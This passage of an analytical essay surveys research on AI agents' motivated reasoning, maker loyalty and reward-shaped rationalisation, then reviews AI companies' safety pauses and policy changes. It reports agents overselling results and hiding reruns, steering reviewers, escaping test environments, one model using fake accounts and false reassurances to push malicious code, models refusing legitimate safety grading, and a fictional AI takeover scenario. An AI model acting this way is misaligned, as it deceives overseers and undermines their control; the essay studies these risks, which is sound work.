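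A model that puts profit first when told to may be following instructions. One reply is that companies give such instructions without wanting their AI to hide safety problems, and that an objective shouldn't change how dangerous a hazard is. The severity ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the form didn't say whether "severity" meant harm to people or to the business. The documents also had no correct answer, so the experiment shows that the instruction changed the models' judgments, but not that it made them less accurate.

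The effect varied greatly between models. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini shifted by more than 15 points under the plain mandate, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model hardly shifted. All eight models are old or small by late 2026 standards. In a small preliminary test, o4-mini's shift fell from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned at greater length, so current models may shift less.

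Blunter instructions can cause more harm. *The Missing Red Line* (2026) reports that models behaved safely without commercial pressure, but grew more willing to harm users as the pressure increased. In 124 cases they invented safety claims, such as that a product was "clinically tested". Instructions that don't mention money can also cause problems. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), researchers asked two coding agents to favour analyses that matched a published paper. One agent's rate of failed tasks fell from 17.8% to 0.5%, partly because it kept working through errors. But both agents abandoned correct judgments that an analysis was impossible, and made up results using numbers from the paper.

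These results suggest that an agent told by an AI company to keep training on schedule might rate a worrying evaluation result as less serious, or never pass it on. The team lead would then receive no memo arguing for a delay. However, nobody has run the profit experiment with documents from an AI company, and a schedule is a narrower objective than profit.

### The same data under another label

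A model's existing beliefs can also shape its conclusions. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents the same data with different labels. In the medical task, the agents analysed 20,000 invented health records to decide whether an exposure, labelled as alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or an unnamed "X", caused throat cancer. In separate questions beforehand, all four agents had rated alcohol the most likely of the three to cause this cancer and vaccination the least likely.

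The data contained a real harmful effect, which an agent could find by adjusting for how people differed before the exposure. But if it also adjusted for follow-up visits and medication use, which came after the exposure, the effect would shrink or vanish. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 consistently reported harm when the exposure was alcohol, but not when it was vaccination. GLM-5.2 reported harm in 100% of the alcohol runs and 12% of the vaccination runs.

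Prior beliefs could justify some of that difference, as they could in the experiments on people. To look for motivated reasoning, Yang made a second set of data in which the exposure was harmless but the flawed adjustment made it look harmful. When the exposure was labeled as vaccination, Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the flawed analysis in 66% of runs if it masked a real harm and in 0% if it made a harmless exposure look harmful. The figures for GLM-5.2 were 72% and 0%. An agent that believed vaccination data needed this adjustment would have used it in both cases.

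The agents also searched for longer after an unwelcome result, much as students in the enzyme experiment retested themselves. After first running the correct analysis on the data showing harm, Claude ran an average of 4.5 further commands when the exposure was vaccination and 1.1 when it was alcohol.

Yang calls this evidence suggestive, and it is weaker in the other two tasks, where the agents looked for fraud in election data labelled as American or Venezuelan and forecast whether an attack by China on Taiwan or by Turkey on Cyprus would succeed. Their conclusions again mostly followed their prior beliefs, but there was less sign of bias in how they worked. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred the flawed medical analysis for either exposure, often because it applied one fixed rule whatever the result. Its conclusions about the election data still changed with the country label.

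None of these beliefs served a developer. The bias would matter to the team lead if the agent already believed that long evaluations seldom find anything. It might then keep reanalysing an alarming result until it no longer looked alarming, but accept a reassuring one immediately. An agent that expected danger would do the opposite.

### Favouring the company that built the model

Models sometimes favour their maker without being told to. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular AI company. Claude models gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic than if it was OpenAI. Their answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely disclosed that it had changed the estimate. GPT models showed no bias on this question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was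 slightly biased against Google. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, which probably makes Claude look worse by comparison.

OpenAI's models did favour their maker in a different test. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable about their own company's controversies than one would expect from how they discussed those of the other companies. Finke and Casper found no evidence of this for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means complete favouritism.

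In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told older models which AI they were, sometimes falsely. In 20 of 24 tests, the models favoured job candidates or software associated with the identity they were given, so part of the bias may depend on little more than the name a model is told is its own.

A model loyal to Anthropic wouldn't always favour speed, since it could reasonably decide that a safety failure would hurt the company more than nine days of idle chips. The better reason for concern is that a model's preferences can easily influence its estimates. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user would donate to a good or bad cause depending on whether the answer exceeded a threshold. In one run with Claude Opus 4.6, the donation would go to the good cause if the answer was below 40 million.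 The model started at 54 million, then lowered its assumption about spots per giraffe several times and finished at 36 million, while insisting that it was giving its honest estimate.

An agent estimating how often two safety evaluations disagree also has to make assumptions, and could adjust them in the same way. An overseer who checked each assumption separately might find nothing wrong. But the models in the giraffe test favoured what they considered morally good, so a model that saw the safety evaluation as the good cause might exaggerate the case for waiting.

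### Training a model to justify what earned a reward

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested whether training can make a model lean toward particular choices. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, on copies of a small open model, Llama 3 8B. They rewarded one copy for choosing safe options and another for choosing gambles. They rewarded other copies for preferring immediate benefits, for preferring delayed ones, or for complying with harmful requests. They then gave each copy written instructions to follow principles opposed to the behaviour they had rewarded.

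As training continued, the copies increasingly ignored the principles and reinterpreted them to justify doing so. In one example, the principles required the copy trained on safe choices to pick the option with the highest possible payoff. It picked the guaranteed option and argued that certainty was the highest payoff. The copy trained on gambles was required to minimise risk, but argued that the possible reward was worth the risk. Since the copies justified both caution and risk-taking, they were defending whatever had earned them rewards and had no general preference for boldness.

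Some of these justifications persuaded another AI. Howe and Carroll asked a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to judge whether the answers followed the principles. In a few cases, it correctly marked an answer wrong when it saw the answer alone, but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. In one case, the trained copy was supposed to choose the option with the greatest long-term value, either a good sword now or a legendary one in a year. It took the good sword, arguing that it might not need one in a year, and the judge agreed.

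The test instructions probably exaggerated the effect. Except in the harmful-request test, the model had to say what it wanted to do and then explain how the principles supported that choice, which encourages rationalisation. Howe and Carroll report that motivated reasoning still increased meaningfully when the model did not have to state its preference first, but by less. The model was also small, and every training example rewarded the behaviour that the principles later prohibited. Most frontier models could detect the motivated reasoning.

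### How approval could teach an agent to agree

An agent could learn haste even if no one deliberately rewarded it. In Howe and Carroll's method, the model writes 16 answers to each prompt, a scorer rates them, and training makes the highest-rated answer more likely and the lowest-rated less likely. A company could train a research agent in a similar way by having it write memos on many decisions, recording which memos overseers approved, and training it to write more like those.

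If overseers more readily approve memos that argue for speed, the approved memos will tend to share that conclusion as well as have better evidence than the rejected ones. The record of approvals doesn't show which of these led to approval, so training will reinforce both. Arguing for speed is probably easier to learn, because an agent can recommend starting early without understanding anything about safety evaluations.

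In the earlier example, the overseer approved 50 of 100 proposals for speed and 19 of 100 for caution. Suppose an agent starts by arguing for each side equally often, and each round of training makes it write in the proportions the overseer approved. The share of its memos that argue for speed rises to 72% after one round (50/69), 87% after two, and 95% after three.

The overseer in the example approved sound proposals more often than unsound ones, so training could improve the arguments in the agent's memos while removing most of its objections. An overseer would see an agent that was right more often and easier to work with. The company would notice the missing objections only if it had another way to find out when the agent should have objected.

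If each memo comes with a schedule or its reader's name, training could also teach an agent to recommend speed to a product lead and delay to a safety lead. Howe and Carroll suggest that models might target their reasoning at particular users, but they didn't test this. They also doubt that a frontier company would train a model entirely on flawed approvals, and they leave open whether a small share of flawed approvals would do proportionate harm or none.

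In experiments on sycophantic AI, people rated agreeable chatbots more highly, which supports the first step of this account. No published experiment has tested the remaining steps with overseers and research memos. The account doesn't apply when a benchmark replaces the overseer's approval, as it did for Chen and colleagues' agents, but that is rarely possible for what Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks.

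### Research reports that oversell

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks models have already learned to look successful from poor grading of hard-to-check work. In the April 2026 Redwood Research essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult research and software projects. The models often skipped the harder parts of a task and reported that they had finished. Some blamed time constraints that didn't exist.

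The reports also misled other AIs, including some reviewers that had been told to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Agents that arranged their own reviews sometimes wrote instructions that made the reviewers less critical. In one project, several agents worked separately to improve the same score, and Greenblatt asked another agent to compare and combine their methods. That agent did not clearly point out that one method worked by cheating, so Greenblatt wasted time combining it with the rest. When Greenblatt asked directly, the agent immediately said that the method was cheating.

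Greenblatt suspects that these problems come more from unreflective habits learned in training than from any hidden long-term goal, and had not seen the models tell clear, deliberate lies. The essay reports one person's experience on tasks near the limit of what the models could do. Greenblatt also estimated a 70% chance that these exact problems would be greatly reduced within a year.

Half a year later, newer models were still overselling. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method that matched a recent human invention neither had seen. After adjustment for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's produced no real improvement.

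Both agents reran nearly identical training runs, which made their methods look better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol's report didn't mention its reruns at all. Both reports also described the agents' methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye found the reports misleading mostly because of what they omitted, so an overseer could check every sentence and still overestimate the result.

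Agents can also overstate how carefully they have checked something. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Tosato (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files containing planted faults. In 68% of runs, the agent didn't read every file, and in 80% of those runs it either claimed to have read them all or didn't disclose the gap, so about 55% of all runs were misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read everything. If an agent falsely reports finishing a safety review, the company skips part of the check without anyone deciding to.

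Serious cases seem much rarer in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. That study counted only severe cases, while Tosato counted any undisclosed gap in reviews designed to reveal them. A laboratory's research probably falls between the two, with harder tasks than most coding sessions but more expert supervision.

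### When models argue for caution

An agent that exaggerates its success will favour speed only if speed counts as success in its task. An agent responsible for a training run succeeds when the run starts. One responsible for finding dangers succeeds when it finds some, so it might oversell a weak result as a serious warning. Greenblatt asked an AI to look for problems in some work that had none, and the AI kept asking where the problem was.

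Some models are also more cautious than their users want. Howe and Carroll first tried to have Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet score their model's answers to harmful requests. Both refused to score most of the answers, even after the researchers explained that the work was for AI safety. In the profit experiment, models with no mandate recommended telling the board in about three-quarters of cases, even though an expert offered reassurance every time. An overseer of those models might fairly complain that they warn too often.

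These results suggest that models lean towards the objective in their instructions, the beliefs they already hold or the behaviour that training rewarded. An AI company's schedule and its overseers' approval may both favour speed, so its agents could argue for speed without preferring it in general. If so, giving one agent a different objective might be enough to change its advice. A researcher could test this by giving the team lead's evaluation records to two copies of the same agent, one responsible for the schedule and the other for the evaluation. If the agent's bias follows its objective, each copy should find more support for its own side. If both copies favour starting even when the records support waiting, the agent is biased towards speed itself.

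The only hint that a model dislikes safety work itself is second-hand. Greenblatt heard that an earlier Anthropic model sometimes made up bad reasons why a particular safety research programme wouldn't help, apparently because it disliked the research. A quick attempt to reproduce this with a single prompt on Opus 4.5 and 4.6 found no obvious sign of it.

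## What AI companies have decided and what researchers expect

An agent that favors its company's schedule does harm only if its overseers let the schedule take priority. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough about their decisions to show how they treat safety checks when a rival is close or something has gone wrong. Since April 2025, both have made a written safety policy depend partly on what competitors do. Both have also stopped training that they could have continued.

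### Rules with an exception for rivals

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide what safeguards a dangerous capability requires. In the April 2025 version, the company added that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

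The clause has a reasonable argument behind it. If a rival has already released a model that helps people break into power stations, holding back a similar model protects few people. But while a rival's release is easy to confirm, an adjustment's effect on overall risk is what Bowkis and colleagues would call a fuzzy question. An AI agent could draft an assessment of that effect in an afternoon, for executives who expect to lose customers every day until it is finished. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge the adjustment publicly is probably the most useful condition, because outsiders can check whether the company kept it.

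Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. The company also separated the measures it would take regardless of what others did from those it recommended for the whole industry. It argued, as it has elsewhere, that if one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace.

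The change in wording shifted the burden of proof. The company had promised to stop training unless someone could show that the safeguards were ready, but without that promise, training continues unless the company's leaders decide to stop it.

Neither change proves that anyone's judgment was distorted. The race models predict that companies with accurate beliefs would do the same, and a company that no longer intends to keep a promise does better to withdraw it openly than to break it. However, a promise to stop matters most when a company has the most to lose by stopping, which is also when the company would most welcome an argument for withdrawing the promise. People made both changes and gave competition as a reason without needing an AI to suggest it.

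### Pauses after agents escaped

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the break-in caught OpenAI officials unaware.

OpenAI announced a slowdown on August 18. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. The framework, which lets OpenAI relax its requirements when a rival does, therefore also helped to slow the company down.

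According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, but continued smaller runs and evaluations.

Anthropic followed at the start of September. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

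Mythos 5 also tried to talk a person out of a safety check in late July, during a hacking evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) recounts that the model used a fake account to submit malicious code to an open-source project and a second to endorse it. The model then emailed the project's maintainer to press for approval, and gave false reassurances to a user who asked questions. The attempt failed because people were vigilant. The maintainer was a stranger with no particular reason to want the code, so the case is little evidence of how an overseer who has been hoping to hear that a run can start would respond.

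OpenAI paused training a second time in late September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that agents had escaped a secure test environment again the previous weekend, and that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the first attack had not been enough.

Between the two pauses, someone at OpenAI must have judged the upgraded environment safe enough for the work done in it. That judgment was welcome because it let the work continue, but it was wrong. It may still have been reasonable at the time, since new security systems often have faults that only show up under attack. To find out whether it was, an investigator would need to know what evidence the company had, how hard it looked for weaknesses, and whether it would have accepted equally thin evidence that the environment was unsafe. OpenAI did announce the second pause,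 which suggests that it didn't explain away the new escape.

*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that both companies had run the models without safeguards that they use on public versions in the tests where the incidents occurred. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" when its agents attacked Hugging Face. There can be a good reason to leave safeguards off, because one that blocks hacking also stops researchers from measuring how well a model can hack. But the test environment then has to contain whatever the model does. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, thinks the missing safeguards may have contributed to some of the incidents, though he did not say which.

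All three pauses came after something had visibly gone wrong. This fits Irving's view that companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence. The pauses are therefore little evidence of how a company responds to a warning before anything has gone wrong, which is the situation the team lead faces.

### A delay that no incident forced

Anthropic's next delay is a better comparison. In his September essay on pacing, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a badly behaved group of agents might do. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger.

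Anthropic committed to the first step of the September plan, which was to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The other steps required agreement among companies in democratic countries, probably with government help, and then agreement with authoritarian governments.

Within a day, the heads of OpenAI, Google and xAI endorsed the idea of a slowdown, according to Connor Martin in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Martin describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each company would slow down if it were sure the others would not take advantage. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell in the week of the announcements.

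On November 30, Anthropic announced a delay of its own in an essay by its CEO, Dario Amodei. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, at least six weeks later than planned. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reason given, which was that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary, and that the essay appeared less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut.

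This is close to the reverse of the invented case. People with a large run to start, investors to please and rivals a few months behind concluded that they weren't ready, so overseers don't always talk themselves into the conclusion they would welcome. But one decision can't show how often the same people decide the other way, and a chief executive who has publicly argued for slowing down also has a reputational reason to delay.

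Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was moving its chips to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a company using a public promise as cover would risk being exposed by a whistleblower. Anthropic's internal evaluators could settle this by comparing the company's plans for its chips before and after the decision.

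In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. That promise depends on a change of belief, and motivated reasoning affects what people believe. A promise to stop after a particular test result would be harder to evade through such reasoning.

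### What six weeks achieves

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project used their forecasting model to estimate the effect of the announced six-week delay. Their median estimate is that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though they think this is slightly too low. The effect is presumably small mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run and not its research. Its staff and agents can keep improving older models and looking for better methods, so the run may be more productive when it starts.

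Amodei, by contrast, calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He measures the delay against Anthropic's lead rather than, as Lifland does, against the arrival of dangerous AI. If Lifland is right, the delay may reduce Anthropic's lead by less than Amodei suggests, because most of the work behind that lead has continued. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn.

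An agent could cite Lifland's estimate in a memo arguing either that the company should drop the delay because it achieves almost nothing, or that the company should keep it because it does almost no harm. Both arguments leave out the delay's main purpose, which is to give Anthropic time to protect the files that contain its models and to improve the models' alignment. An overseer should judge the six-week delay mostly by whether that work is done when it ends.

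Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lifland's group expects this to matter more than the pretraining delay if Anthropic applies it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. The group estimates that it would then postpone the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In the group's forecasting model, that would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

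The waiting period also makes delay the default. A new model stays out of capability research until the 14 days are over, so anyone who wants to use it sooner has to argue for an exception. Anthropic calls the measure an experiment, which leaves the company free to end it.

Lifland welcomes both steps but thinks they fall far short. In his view, making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, and no American company or government can accept such a slowdown without an agreement with China.

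Whether a company should go further alone depends heavily on how it rates itself. The commenter who mentioned OpenAI's slowdown suggested, as an illustration, that a company might see an 80% chance of a good outcome if it develops AI quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. Suppose that stopping alone had a chance p of bringing about a wider slowdown, and that a slowdown had a 95% chance of ending well. Stopping would then be the better choice when

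0.6 + 0.35p > 0.8

which requires p to be above 57%. If the company has flattered itself and its true figure is 65%, then p has to be above only 14%. An overestimate of 15 points in the company's own carefulness could therefore change the decision completely, and few people inside a company would find such an overestimate unwelcome.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI made its own proposal the day Amodei's essay was published. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before each increase.

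A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for industry-wide limits with perplexity as the shared measure, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text as a single number, so companies could tell whether a rival had passed the limit. But later training or better tools can make a model much more capable without improving its text prediction, and a company near the limit would have a strong incentive to use them.

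OpenAI's proposal puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build the stronger system. Someone would still have to decide which safeguards are adequate, and that standard is not clearly defined. The proposal also binds nobody until others join, unlike Anthropic's six weeks, which began without waiting for a rival. Both a company that sincerely wants limits and one that expects the talks to fail would propose them, so the proposal alone is weak evidence of what OpenAI would give up.

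### A safety claim and its reviewers

Companies also decide how dangerous their current models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), one of the longest published assessments, makes eight claims to support the company's view that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Part of the argument resembles the memo in the invented case. Anthropic infers from its experience with earlier models that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may notice more often than it believes that they are being tested.

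METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

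The welcome conclusion was probably true, but the argument for it was still weak. That weakness is easy to overlook because nothing goes wrong. The conclusion also won't stay true, since a model that is safe because of its limited capabilities becomes less safe as it improves. An overseer who remembers only that the last report was right will trust the next one too much.

METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose an overseer is 80% sure that the risk is low. If a report would call the risk low 95% of the time when it is low and 70% of the time when it is high, reading that verdict should raise their confidence only to 84%. These figures are invented, but they show that a long and careful document can carry little information if the same process would usually have reached the same verdict when the risk was high.

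Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. That counts in the company's favour, though a reviewer who needs permission to publish, like an auditor paid by its client, depends on the company under review.

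A second review followed in November, this time with extensive access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

Anthropic's August report also lists a change to that threshold since the previous report. Such a change may be justified as researchers learn what the threshold should measure. But a company that writes the threshold, revises it, and judges whether a model has crossed it has several chances to reach the answer it prefers, and each decision may look reasonable by itself. METR's disagreement is useful because its staff have no run to start, whether or not the models have crossed the threshold.

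### Where an AI's argument would appear

The public record shows that competition affects what companies promise, and that they sometimes choose delay anyway. It contains no case of a company saying that it reversed a safety decision because of an AI's argument. The lack of such cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because an AI's influence on a decision would seldom become public. Companies announce the decisions of chief executives and boards, with reasons suited to an announcement, so the public would not hear about a team lead who skipped a nine-day evaluation after reading an AI's memo.

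Companies also have a reason to publicize their delays, which make them look responsible, but they rarely write about delays they considered and rejected. Someone who counted announcements would therefore probably overestimate how cautious companies are.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* already includes a review, about two pages long, in which Claude evaluates the company's own risk assessment. Such a review could catch mistakes that tired people miss. It could also give readers a second opinion that isn't independent, because Anthropic trained Claude. To find out which, Anthropic could give Claude several versions of the assessment with planted errors, some making the models look safer and others more dangerous, and see which errors it finds.

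Researchers could learn much more from internal records than from announcements. A company that kept its agents' memos and its overseers' replies could run the matched-argument test on real decisions.

The companies' staff don't all want the same conclusion. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns in 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), he describes talks he has since given to employees of AI companies, where he found "conflicted feelings" and people asking whether they should stop. Some overseers might therefore be relieved to read a well-argued memo for delay. Mills also reports financial pressure against delay. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and the leading developers will have to outpace their competitors to earn it back.

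### A vote in a fictional company

Because there is so little direct evidence, researchers have imagined how such a decision might go. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its main characters work at OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI agents do nearly all its research.

In the scenario's September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find suggestive but inconclusive signs that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them. A Chinese rival is about two months behind. In October, after a memo about the findings leaks, a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 or to restrict it and slow down. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4 after some quick fixes, Agent-4 builds a successor that is loyal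 to Agent-4, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers, and returns to a model that people can understand better. Humans stay in control in that ending.

In the scenario, people make the case for continuing, and they need only inconclusive evidence and a close competitor to do so. A highly persuasive AI appears later, when Agent-4's successor has become the leaders' most trusted adviser. If the scenario is realistic, a company could make the most dangerous decision without skilled manipulation by an AI, simply because its leaders wanted to stay ahead. An agent's memo would then be less a cause of the decision than a convenient justification for it.

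A scenario isn't evidence that events will follow it. Its writers chose the ambiguous warning and the two-month lead to make the choice hard, and they wrote the endings to show what they thought was at stake. Since then, real companies have loosened promises in one month and stopped training in another, a mixed record that the story's single vote doesn't capture.

### Trusting an adviser that is usually right

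The AI Futures Project also turned *AI 2027* into a tabletop exercise in which participants play companies and governments. At one point, they have to decide how persuasive AI would be once it outperforms people at every job that can be done remotely and makes AI research a hundred times faster. One person who has run several of these exercises thinks most participants underestimate this.

The argument depends more on the official's incentives than on the AI's eloquence. A busy official has an AI adviser that has been right many times, including once when ignoring it had serious consequences. The same AI summarises the official's documents and chooses which counterarguments they see. An official who doubts the AI gets less done than colleagues who trust theirs. When the AI eventually makes a false claim, it looks like all the true ones, and the official has no particular reason to check it.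 The argument assumes a worst case in which the AI is deliberately lying and nobody has taken precautions.

A critic replied that people already live with advisers like this. Human experts exaggerate the threats in their own field and bring their politics to work, the critic said, and governments have survived because politicians don't simply do what experts tell them. In the critic's view, this changes only when decision-makers can no longer follow the subject even with help from rival advisers, and so have to defer to the AI because it is more competent. The critic would call that a problem of building trustworthy advisers, and thinks "persuasion" is the wrong word for it. The organiser partly accepted this, but answered that human advisers have done limited damage because the people they advised still did most of the thinking.

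Persuasion and deference need different remedies. Stripping a memo down to its facts, or having someone else present them, may help against persuasion. But a plainer memo won't help if the overseer is deferring to the agent, because the overseer is then relying on the agent's record and hardly weighing the argument.

A good record can also be misleading. Suppose an agent was right in 89 of its 90 memos on routine matters but in only six of its ten memos on safety checks. It was right 95% of the time overall, but an overseer who trusts it on that record will be wrong about four of the ten safety checks. To avoid this, a company would have to score the agent separately on safety questions, and it may take years to find out who was right on those.

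An overseer who simply defers to the agent will follow its advice to wait as readily as its advice to start. One who trusts it only when it recommends starting is showing a preference for welcome conclusions instead. The comparison of two equally strong memos would therefore distinguish these explanations too. In practice they could combine, since people may find it easier to trust an adviser who has mostly told them what they hoped to hear.

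### What researchers tell interviewers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees mostly agreed that agents would progress from assistants to independent developers, but disagreed about what would happen next. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive progress than company researchers. This may be because company researchers know more about what is coming, or because they find it easier to believe that their own work will have enormous effects.

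Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the AI systems with the most advanced coding and research abilities for internal use. If they are right, outsiders will see less of the agents that advise overseers and of the decisions those agents influence. The interviewees were split on whether regulators should set fixed red lines, but nearly all favoured more transparency.

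Less opinion is available on the narrower question of AI persuasion inside companies, and it is more divided. Levy and colleagues surveyed eight researchers, who mostly considered it realistic that an AI could persuade people to make decisions that weaken human control, such as relaxing safety standards under pressure, but disagreed widely about which decisions carried the most risk.

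## What accident inquiries found about schedule pressure

AI companies publish little about how they decide on delays, so the fullest accounts of such decisions come from elsewhere. After NASA lost two Space Shuttles, investigators questioned both the engineers who had asked for more time or information and the managers who had wanted to proceed.

### The evening before the Challenger launch

On January 27, 1986, NASA called off a launch of the Shuttle Challenger because of high crosswinds and planned to try again the next morning. Forecasters expected overnight temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit, around −5°C. The forecast alarmed engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the Shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster, and hot gas leaking through a joint could destroy the Shuttle.

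The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the evening in its 1986 report. The engineers knew that cold made the rubber O-rings harder and slower to seal. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. They also knew that the worst soot leak past a first O-ring had come on the coldest launch so far, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C). But a launch at 75°F had also leaked some soot, and Boisjoly had been trying since October to get better data on how the rubber behaved in the cold.

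In a call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon. In a longer call at 8:45, its vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching until the O-rings reached 53°F. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, objected. George Hardy said he was appalled, though he added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, replied that NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature and had flown 24 times without one. He said that under Thiokol's rule, NASA might not be able to launch until April. Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when asked.

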